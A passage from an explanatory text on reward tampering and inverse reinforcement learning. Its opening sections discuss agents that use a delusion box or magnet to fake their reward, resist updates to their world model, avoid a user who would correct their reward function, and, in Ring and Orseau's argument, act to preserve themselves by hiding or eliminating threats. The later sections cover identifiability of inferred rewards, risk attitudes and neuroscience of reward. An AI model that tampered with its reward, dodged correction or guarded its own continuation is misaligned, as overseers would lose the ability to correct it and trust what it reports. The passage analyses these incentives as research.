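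| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because the box hides what it is trying to learn |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

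p > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 91%.

The goal-seeking agent has a utility function and receives no reward, yet it uses the box too, because its utility depends only on what it observes. The important distinction is therefore between valuing a state of the world and valuing the evidence for it. Dewey's U can take the agent's actions into account as well as its observations, so it can assign lower utility to histories in which the agent tampered. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a function of the history that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

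The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world. It has a reason to keep doing so, because once its reward is fixed at the maximum, the main threat to future reward is that something will stop or alter the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the best policy for a reward maximiser with a delusion box is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent has to replace all its observations, so it might first look for a safe place, which could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than proofs.

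### Utility over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these results apply to agents whose utility depends only on observations. His agent first learns a model of its environment, including the parts it can't observe, during a training period. Its utility function refers to things in that model. A designer who wants the agent to keep John Smith healthy can't know in advance how the model will represent him, so the utility function contains a description of him, such as his name, address and some photographs, and a procedure for matching that description to something in the model. The agent then averages the utility over the possible hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the agent's history.

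Hibbard proves that a simple agent of this kind leaves the box alone. Its environment has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the hidden one. The box would let it replace both observations with any values it chose, but it would then lose the information it needs to work out the hidden variable. After 50 steps without real observations, there is about a 40% chance that at least one error has disrupted the pattern. The agent can't influence the hidden variable in this example, so it can raise its score only by predicting that variable more accurately.

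This approach has several drawbacks. A description may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. No known algorithm finds the best model, so a practical agent has to use an approximation. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but thinks that agents without one will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

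That reply doesn't cover a model that is accurate but that the designer can't read, which is a real possibility if the model is a neural network. Even a readable model may not stay readable. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the utility function still uses the first number as the probability of state 1, the agent will start doing the opposite of what it did before, although the world hasn't changed. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to resist updates to its model.

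### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent can also use a reward function without trying to maximise the rewards it will later receive. Everitt and colleagues analyse a proposal that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state s when the reward function has settings θ. At step k, the agent can add up future rewards in two ways:

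- By the settings in force at each future step: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)
- By the settings in force now: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

An agent that scores each future step by the reward settings in force at that step can raise its total by changing those settings. If it instead scores every future step by its present settings, θₖ, it gains nothing directly from changing them, because the formula still uses θₖ after the change.

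Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly give 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs itself.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. A standard reward maximiser changes both settings to 1 and pushes all three objects in, for a reward of 3 at each step. That result is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 under the initial settings, while pushing in only the two rocks is worth 2. An agent that judges outcomes by its current settings therefore avoids the sign-flipping squares.

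How this agent treats the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it foresees that the user's correction would make it gather diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds after the correction. Judging by the present reward function thus removes a reason to tamper with that function, but it can also lead an agent to protect a mistake in it.

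The argument holds only if the settings affect the world solely through the agent's actions. If others can inspect them, the agent might change them to convince people that it will cooperate. Using the present reward function also doesn't prevent tampering with its *inputs*. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and its present reward function would still reward the false position. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. They find that, under their assumptions, combining the two methods removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, though the designer still has to find a good reward function.

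### What an observer can tell

Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot watches it for a year, and throughout that time the counter matches the number of cans in every state the robot can reach. A reward maximiser and a utility maximiser would then take the same actions, so both hypotheses about the robot predict the owner's observations equally well. The year of observation therefore doesn't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses, and a second year like it wouldn't either.

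The difference in behaviour can appear as an agent becomes more intelligent, even if what it maximises stays the same. In the chess example from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, rewards for winning are enough to make a moderately intelligent robot try to win, and only a more intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors.

Even if the robot has a magnet, its behaviour may not show whether it maximises reward or utility. A reward maximiser might leave the magnet alone because it doesn't know what the magnet does, doubts that the trick works, or expects to lose by using it. Suppose the robot can collect 2 cans at every step, for a reward of 2, while using the magnet gives a reward of 10 once, after which the owner switches the robot off for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting cans is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so a reward maximiser leaves the magnet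 alone. With a discount factor of 0.5, collecting cans is worth only 4, so it uses the magnet.

If the robot knows that the magnet works and that nobody will punish it, its choice is more informative, but still ambiguous. A robot that uses the magnet might be maximising reward, or it might be a goal-seeker that wants to *see* a high number on the counter. A robot that refuses might care about cans, or it might want accurate observations because it is trying to learn about the office.

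## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover?

An owner watching the can-collecting robot may be unable to tell whether it maximises reward or utility. That usually doesn't matter for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is used only to find a reward function that would explain the robot's behaviour.

### The problem and its uses

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) first posed the problem in machine learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms and proposed two uses, one of which is to find out what a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bees' foraging and birdsong as examples, where nobody can look up the reward function.

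The other use is learning from demonstrations. A good driver balances many considerations that are hard to write as a formula but easy to demonstrate. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn the task from an expert's demonstrations, treating the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

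*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question, which predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL), to Rudolf Kalman. In 1964 he asked whether one can work out the costs a controller is minimising by watching it act optimally. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Their version for repeated choices, dynamic discrete choice, uses nearly the same mathematics as modern IRL.

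### When does a reward explain a policy?

Ng and Russell start with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state. The policy is optimal if and only if

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here R is the list of rewards for the states, P is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, Pₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that the agent can't do better by taking some other action once and then going back to its policy.

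Suppose a bee can forage in clover or lavender, and at each step it either stays or flies to the other patch. It always flies to the lavender and stays there. Let C and L be the rewards for a step in the clover and the lavender. Starting in the lavender rather than the clover changes only the first reward, so the returns differ by L − C, and the optimality condition becomes L ≥ C.

Rewards of 1 for lavender and 0 for clover satisfy this, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggest maximising the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, with a penalty for large rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the result is 1 for lavender and −1 for clover. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of reward, both rewards are 0. The bee's behaviour is the same in each case, so these numbers come from the observer's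 choice of limits and penalty.

### Whose reward is it?

In reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the task an agent faces. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use "environment" to mean a Markov decision process without its reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis similarly separate the environment from the agent's preferences, and the observer knows only the environment.

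In IRL, the reward is a property of the agent. Two programs that train on the same task have the same reward function by definition, but IRL can assign different reward functions to two bees in the same meadow. The reward in IRL therefore serves as a utility, and Rawat and Rust use the two words interchangeably.

However, this utility is restricted. It is usually a discounted sum of rewards, so the coin collector's utility doesn't fit unless the state includes the coin total. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that their approach could also estimate utilities that aren't sums.

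The older usage still appears in places. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also describe the agent as obtaining rewards from the environment that are hidden from the observer, and Cao and colleagues write of the reward an agent "faces". If L measures the nectar in the lavender, it will change when the nectar runs low, but if it measures a fondness for lavender, it may not. The two readings fit the same observations but can lead to different predictions about another meadow.

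*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) treats the reward as the sum of a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks. When someone parks a car, the task's part rewards getting into the space, and the person's part covers things like not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

### Inferring a reward from imperfect choices

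Real agents don't always take the same action in the same situation. Suppose a commuter can take a 30-minute direct train or a 25-minute route with one change, and she takes the direct train on four days out of five. If we assume she always chooses optimally, she must value both routes exactly equally.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis allow for imperfect choices by assuming that the agent follows a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

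π(a | s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, b)), summed over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number η measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At η = 0 it chooses at random, and when η is large it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose each minute of travel gives the commuter a reward of −1, and compare two hypotheses: that she doesn't mind changing trains, and that she minds a change as much as 10 extra minutes. With η = 0.2, the probability that she takes the direct train each day is 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. The observed week is about 20 times as probable under the second. If we started with even odds, we should now be about 95% confident that she dislikes changes.

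In general, the observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function, and a prior over policies for each reward function. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × the average of Π π(aₜ | sₜ) over the policies that R might produce

The product is the probability of the observed actions under one policy. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out because they are the same for every candidate reward. They still affect the result through Q, since an action's value depends on where it leads.

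The conclusion also depends on η. With η = 0.02, the same week favours the second hypothesis by only 1.35 to 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore give η a prior too and infer it along with the reward. They approximate the posterior by repeatedly drawing a candidate reward function and a value of η, calculating the resulting policy, and accepting or rejecting the candidate according to how well that policy predicts the actions. An earlier Bayesian method by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had no separate prior over policies.

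They also describe a version that treats the rewards the agent received as another unknown. It alternates between estimating the sequence of rewards and updating the reward function to match, so it infers both a reward function and a reward signal. That makes sense for an animal receiving food pellets out of the observer's sight, but the commuter receives no such signal. The method also requires a strong assumption about how rewards vary between occasions.

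In tests on randomly generated problems, including mazes where a move succeeded only 70% of the time, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred a reward function from a demonstrator and then calculated the best policy for it. With the basic method, this policy consistently scored better than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's true reward function. The version that also inferred the received rewards was less consistent, and three earlier methods brought no improvement on average. An observer can therefore learn what an agent prefers without copying its mistakes. However, the demonstrators were programs that followed the softmax rule, so the model of their behaviour was correct by design. The model may be wrong for people, which can lead the observer to mistake their errors for preferences.

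### Maximum causal entropy

Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to many reward functions, but it is difficult to use in large environments. Maximum causal entropy IRL normally returns a single reward function, and researchers have extended it to much larger problems. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this method as the most popular formulation of IRL.

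The method summarises behaviour by its average features. The commuter's trips average 29 minutes and 0.2 changes. Many policies might have the same averages, so the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the most random policy that matches them. "Causal" means that the randomness of each action is measured given only what the agent knows at the time. Maximising the randomness of the whole course of events instead would favour actions with uncertain outcomes, even if the agent had no liking for risk.

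The same policy is optimal for an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the features plus a bonus for randomising, and those weights define the inferred reward function. To find the weights, an algorithm starts with a guess and compares the resulting policy with the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than under the policy, and lowers the weight of any that is less common.

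With only two routes, the policy can match the averages only by taking the direct train 80% of the time. If the randomness bonus has a weight of 1, the direct train's reward must be higher than the other route's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Penalties of 0.2 per minute and 2.39 per change produce that difference, making a change as bad as about 12 minutes. But penalties of 0.1 per minute and 1.89 per change also produce it, making a change as bad as about 19 minutes. We couldn't tell which penalties are right from more data on the same two routes, but we could if we saw her choose among other routes.

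The randomness can also be understood in more than one way. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that affects the choice. For example, the commuter may have avoided changing trains on Tuesday because she had a heavy suitcase. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if these hidden influences follow a particular distribution, the model predicts the same behaviour as one in which the agent values randomness. Gleave and Toyer interpret the same randomness as a way to model mistakes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on travel behaviour, warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving the reward different meanings.

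### Why the answer isn't unique

Even an observer with unlimited data on one agent in one environment can't find a unique reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule it out if we assume only that the agent acts optimally. Observations are more informative under the softmax rule, because an agent with no preferences would then choose each route half the time. The commuter's choices over the week are about 2.5 times as probable if she dislikes changes, with η = 0.2, as if she is indifferent.

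Adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy in a maze with an exit, but in a process that never ends it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Under the softmax rule, a multiplier greater than 1 makes the agent choose the better action more often, but dividing η by the same number cancels the effect. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an agent has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

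Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose someone lives inland or on the coast and can move at any time. She gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the coast, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 0 inland and 10 on the coast.

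| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inland | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move to the coast | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Stay on the coast | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Move inland | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

If she starts inland, moves to the coast and stays there, shaping adds 9 at first and then subtracts 1 at every later step. The later losses have a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the return doesn't change. If she starts on the coast, shaping lowers her return by 10 whether she stays for good or leaves at once. In general, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel except the potential of the starting state:

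γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Yet one reward function seems to describe a person who enjoys every day by the sea, and the other a person who enjoys arriving, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave. No choice the agent makes about where to live, in this environment and with this discount factor, can show which description is right.

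Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy if the agent maximises its return plus λ times an entropy bonus. They let the reward depend on the state and the action. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward function that fits the policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

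Behaviour determines the policy π but does not constrain v. For example, 10 states and 4 actions give 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of v.

If v is 0 everywhere and λ is 1, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this as a particularly simple reward function that fits the observed behaviour. For the commuter, the reward is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the direct train and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the other route. These rewards reproduce her choices perfectly, but they only restate how often she made each one. They also describe an agent with no reason to plan ahead, since every state has the same value. Cao and colleagues point out that many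 IRL methods tacitly assume this.

### What narrows it down

An observer can get a unique reward function by adding an assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one action, for example by setting the reward for staying at home to 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this approach to a broader class of constraints. But if staying at home is in fact pleasant on some days and dull on others, the estimated rewards for the other actions will be wrong.

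More varied observations can narrow the set of possible reward functions without fixing any rewards in advance. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward function determine that function up to a constant if the agents have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The difference has to be large enough to separate immediate rewards from the value of future states.

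In the coastal example, suppose the move also costs a fare of 3. With γ = 0.9, moving there for good is worth 10 − 3 = 7 under both reward functions. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 2 − 3 = −1 under the original function but still 10 − 3 = 7 under the shaped one. If a second person has the same reward function as the first but a γ of 0.5, and stays inland, we can rule out the shaped version. To do this, though, we have to know both discount factors and that the two people share a reward function.

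Changing the environment can rule out shaping in Cao and colleagues' setting because the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as in the table above, changing the environment can't rule out shaping. The added term then depends on the state the agent reaches, so the potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. If the two environments are too similar, the small error in any estimate of a policy can also become a large error in the reward.

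Amin and Singh consider an observer who can choose the environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little, and moving the walls can reveal which. In one arrangement, the agent goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If it discounts by 0.8 per step and stays at whichever square it reaches, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

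If the observer can create any transition probabilities, they can find the whole reward function with a simple procedure. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. In every other state, they then offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for measuring utility, with states instead of holidays. The observer can test many states at once in each environment. With 100 states, it takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to measure the rewards of the rest to within 1% of the difference between the best and worst.

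The recovered reward is still unique only up to a positive affine transformation, like any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Amin and Singh regard this remaining ambiguity as a matter of units, because it doesn't affect an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment. Shaping doesn't add to the ambiguity here, because they assume the reward depends only on the state.

Few observers have that much control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the observer could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

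Amin and colleagues instead vary the part of the reward that comes from the task. Suppose a driver's dislike of blocking a neighbour's car is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If she refuses to do it for a bonus of 0.25 but accepts for 0.5, the number lies between those two values, and further offers can keep halving the range. Because the bonus is known, it also fixes the unit of measurement, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

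When the observer can't choose the tasks, there may never be enough evidence to identify the person's reward function. Amin and colleagues therefore aim only to limit how often a program acting on the person's behalf makes a serious mistake. The program keeps a set of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever its behaviour is bad enough to surprise the person, she demonstrates what she would have done, and the program discards the candidates on the wrong side of a cut through the centre. If the reward function has d unknown numbers and the tolerance is ε, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). If the same task comes up every day, the program can copy her after one demonstration, even though it may never learn why she acts as she does.

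## What goes wrong when a reward is taken for what the agent wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward function from behaviour. Often, though, an observer can already see a number that looks like the reward, such as a worker's pay, a player's score or the activity of certain brain cells. The observer may then skip the inference and assume, sometimes wrongly, that the person wants more of whatever the number measures.

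### A courier's pay

A delivery company pays a courier 12 for route A and 10 for route B, and she takes route B 73% of the time. Suppose her choices follow the logistic rule, which is the softmax rule for two options:

P(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−bD))

Here D is how much more B is worth to her than A, and b is how sensitive her choices are to that difference. A share of 73% means bD is about 1.

An observer who equates pay with preference sets D to 10 − 12 = −2. For bD to equal 1, b must then be −0.5, as if the courier disliked money. An observer who knows from other evidence that b = 0.5 concludes instead that D = 2. The pay contributes −2, so something about route B other than pay, perhaps that it runs along a river, must be worth 4 to the courier. A colleague who also knows b might record only the net result, that B is worth 2 more to the courier than A.

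These accounts fit the courier's past choices equally well, but they make different predictions if the company raises A's pay to 15:

| Account of the courier | D after the pay rise | Predicted share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay is all that counts, and b = −0.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 92% |
| Pay counts, B has an unpaid benefit of 4, and b = 0.5 | 10 + 4 − 15 = −1 | 38% |
| B is worth 2 more than A, and b = 0.5 | 2 | 73% |

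The net figure of 2 correctly described her preferences at the old rates. It fails as a forecast because it includes the pay and so changes when the pay does.

Suppose she now takes B 38% of the time. If k is the unpaid benefit, the two pay schedules give two equations:

- A pays 12: b(k − 2) = 1
- A pays 15: b(k − 5) = −0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3b = 1.5, so b = 0.5 and k = 4. The observer no longer needs to know b in advance. Before the pay rise, b = 1 with a benefit of 3 would have fitted her choices just as well, and so would b = 0.25 with a benefit of 6. Pay helps because it is known and the company can vary it, so we can measure the benefit in money. If the company paid 14 for A, she would choose each route half the time.

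Some values of b and k would fit almost any two percentages, so the exact fit is not evidence for the model. Testing the model requires a third pay schedule. If the model is right and A pays 18, she should take B only 12% of the time. If she doesn't, the benefit may vary from day to day, or an extra unit of pay may matter less to her when she earns more.

Mistaking the pay for her preferences could lead the company to change the pay in a way that backfires. Suppose the company wants more deliveries on route A and believes that b = −0.5. It would cut A's pay to 6 and expect the share of her deliveries on route B to fall to 12%, but that share would rise to 98%.

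In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of Brown University lecture slides, Parr (2024) cautions that IRL isn't obviously sensible in finance and other applications where rewards are grounded in real things. It may make more sense in robotics, where a reward is often just a means of producing behaviour. Nobody needs to infer the courier's pay, because the company's accounts record it. An observer would still have to infer how much she cares about it and what else she cares about.

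### Attitudes to risk

Dislike of risk can also lead a courier to turn down higher average pay. Suppose route A pays either 24 or nothing, with even odds, route B pays a certain 10, and the courier's utility is the square root of what she earns. Then B is worth √10 ≈ 3.16 to her and A is worth ½√24 ≈ 2.45, so she prefers B even if she cares only about money. An observer who assumes that she maximises her average pay would infer that B has an unpaid benefit worth at least 2. The observer would also expect her to stay on B if A paid a certain 12, but she would switch.

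Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent two functions to keep these explanations apart. A reward function r describes the task, and a utility function U describes the agent's attitude to risk. Over H steps, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

If U is a straight line, the agent maximises its expected return, as in ordinary IRL. If U flattens as the return grows, the agent is risk-averse, and if U steepens, the agent is risk-seeking. When the result of every action is certain, the shape of U doesn't affect behaviour, because a larger return always has a higher utility.

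In this model, as with the coin collector, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 when they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble when they already have €1,000. An observer can account for this by adding the running total to the state, but only if the observer knows the rewards, and even then the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In ordinary IRL the observer doesn't know the rewards, so they would have to add the entire history.

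Lazzati and Metelli therefore take the reward as known and infer only the utility function. Even then, watching one person in one environment usually leaves many possible utility functions. Suppose the gamble has even odds. Whether utility is the total raised to the power 0.5 or 0.3, the person takes the €50 when she has nothing and gambles when she has €1,000. But if the prize rises from €150 to €300, a person who starts with nothing gambles if the power is 0.5 and still takes the €50 if it is 0.3.

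They prove that this ambiguity can undermine each obvious use of an inferred utility function. Two functions that explain the same behaviour can have no optimal policy in common once the rewards or the transition probabilities change. Imitating the person isn't safe either, because a policy that is nearly perfect under one function can be much worse under the other. Observing her in more environments helps. In principle, an observer who saw all her optimal policies for every possible reward function and set of transition probabilities could identify U exactly, with its scale fixed by convention.

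Their two algorithms deal with more realistic amounts of data. CATY-UL tests a candidate utility function by estimating how much expected utility the person would be giving up if the candidate were correct. It adds up these estimates over all the environments and accepts the candidate if the sum is small enough.

TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that explains a person's behaviour. It starts with a guess, calculates the best policy for that guess, and compares the totals the policy earns with those the person earns. It then lowers the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often than the person does, and raises the utility of totals that the person reaches more often. After each adjustment, it corrects the function so that more money is never worse. With enough data and rounds, the result is very likely to be close to a function that explains the behaviour.

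To test the model on people, Lazzati and Metelli described a five-step game to 15 members of their lab and asked what they would do at different points. The game has four levels, and players start on the second lowest. At each step a player can:

- Stay on the same level, for €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level.
- Take double that amount, with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level.
- Try to climb, for no pay, with a 1 in 3 chance of going up a level.

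Staying put for the whole game earns €150. The policy with the highest average earnings, about €797, begins by trying to climb, but it has a 30% chance of ending with less than €150.

Ten of the 15 participants chose differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already earned. No ordinary Markov policy allows this, so the result counts against the usual IRL models. It doesn't show that the participants were maximising expected utility, since inconsistent answers could also vary with the amount earned.

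Lazzati and Metelli also calculated how much of the best achievable utility each participant would have given up if a particular utility function were theirs. The average loss was 28% for a straight line, 45% for a risk-seeking curve and 13% for the square root. The participants had also answered eight questions about one-off gambles, by the same method that measured our traveller's utility for Bangkok. The utility functions from those answers had an average loss of 22%, and fitted 12 of the 15 participants worse than the square root did. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't easily apply their attitude to single gambles to a sequence of choices, and that the square root may happen to suit this small game. Two participants' choices in the game fitted all four kinds of utility function to within about 1%, so they revealed almost nothing about those participants' attitude to risk.

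### Reward inside the organism

The courier's pay comes from the company, so it's easy to see that the pay may differ from what she wants. The reward signals in her brain seem closer to her own preferences.

Reinforcement learning treats the source of reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside the body. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) therefore divide an animal's environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the body, and an internal environment, which consists of the systems in the body that produce all of the animal's reward. The agent is only the part of the animal that learns and decides.

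On this picture, the courier's pay and the view of the river both start as sensations. Her internal environment turns them into a reward signal, which might be larger for the river than for an extra 2 in pay. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, takes an evolutionary perspective and argues that reward signals lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between "extrinsic" rewards such as money and "intrinsic" ones such as the enjoyment of an activity.

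Evolution doesn't have to give an organism a reward function that matches evolutionary success. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) summarises how Singh and colleagues define the best reward function for evolution's purposes. Let F(h) be the fitness that results from a life history h. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agents that learn from it the highest expected F(h) over the environments they might be born into. The agents never observe F. In the three-level distinction, F is the selection pressure and the reward is the inner signal.

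In one simulation, an agent could not gain any fitness during the first half of its life. The optimal reward function still rewarded simple behaviours during that period, because the agent would need them for more complex tasks later. An observer of this "childhood" could correctly say that the agent finds play rewarding for its own sake, but it would be a mistake to infer that play was what evolution selected for.

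Neuroscientists also use "reward" in connection with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. According to Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons closely match the temporal-difference error, a quantity from reinforcement learning that measures how far events differ from what the learner predicted:

δₜ = Rₜ + γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁

R is the reward at that moment, and P is the prediction of future rewards. Suppose an animal has learned that a bell means food one step later. The food is worth 1, and γ = 0.9.

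| Event | R | New prediction | Previous prediction | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bell rings unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The food arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The food fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The food is as rewarding as before, but the prediction error is zero when it arrives because the animal expected it. A researcher who used the dopamine response to measure what the animal wants would conclude that it wants the bell and is indifferent to the food. The response is better understood as a signal for correcting predictions, though later research has found that dopamine signals carry other information too.

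### Wanting and liking

Pleasure is another possible meaning of a person's "reward", and what gives people pleasure can also differ from what they pursue. Sotala cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who argued in 1996 that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes. Liking is close to how pleasant something tastes, and wanting is close to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

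A later experiment with rats shows how quickly wanting can change. Rats normally dislike and avoid intensely salty tastes. When researchers deprived rats of salt, the rats started to want it before they had tasted it in that condition, so they couldn't yet have learned that they now liked it. If wanting were simply an average of past rewards, the rats would have kept avoiding the salt, because every earlier taste had been unpleasant. An observer therefore can't infer what an animal wants now from a record of its past rewards. The rats' liking changed along with their wanting, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting conflict between the two.

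People's choices mainly reveal what they want. Suppose the courier's unpaid benefit of 4 comes from the river, which she enjoys. Suppose instead that route B passes a betting shop, which she never enjoys but feels compelled to visit. Her choices could be the same in both cases, and 4 would be the right number for predicting what she does when the pay changes. But moving her permanently to route B as a favour would help her only in the first case.

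Sotala suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that the values that matter most to people involve liking, and that wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. This seems too simple, because a person may want to sit with a dying friend without enjoying any of it, and would hardly call the visit a compulsion.

### Should an AI promote human reward?

Some researchers propose that AI systems should learn what people value and then promote it. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, so the proposal is incomplete until it specifies which one the AI should learn. For example, a person who is trying to give up smoking might have:

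- A disposition to choose, which leads her to light a cigarette after dinner.
- An evaluative attitude, such as the judgement that she would be better off not smoking.
- A learned value that her brain assigns to the action of reaching for the packet.
- A reward function, which includes her innate response to nicotine.

Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning what else to value. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values in a typical human reward function, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships aren't in it, because people have to learn to value them.

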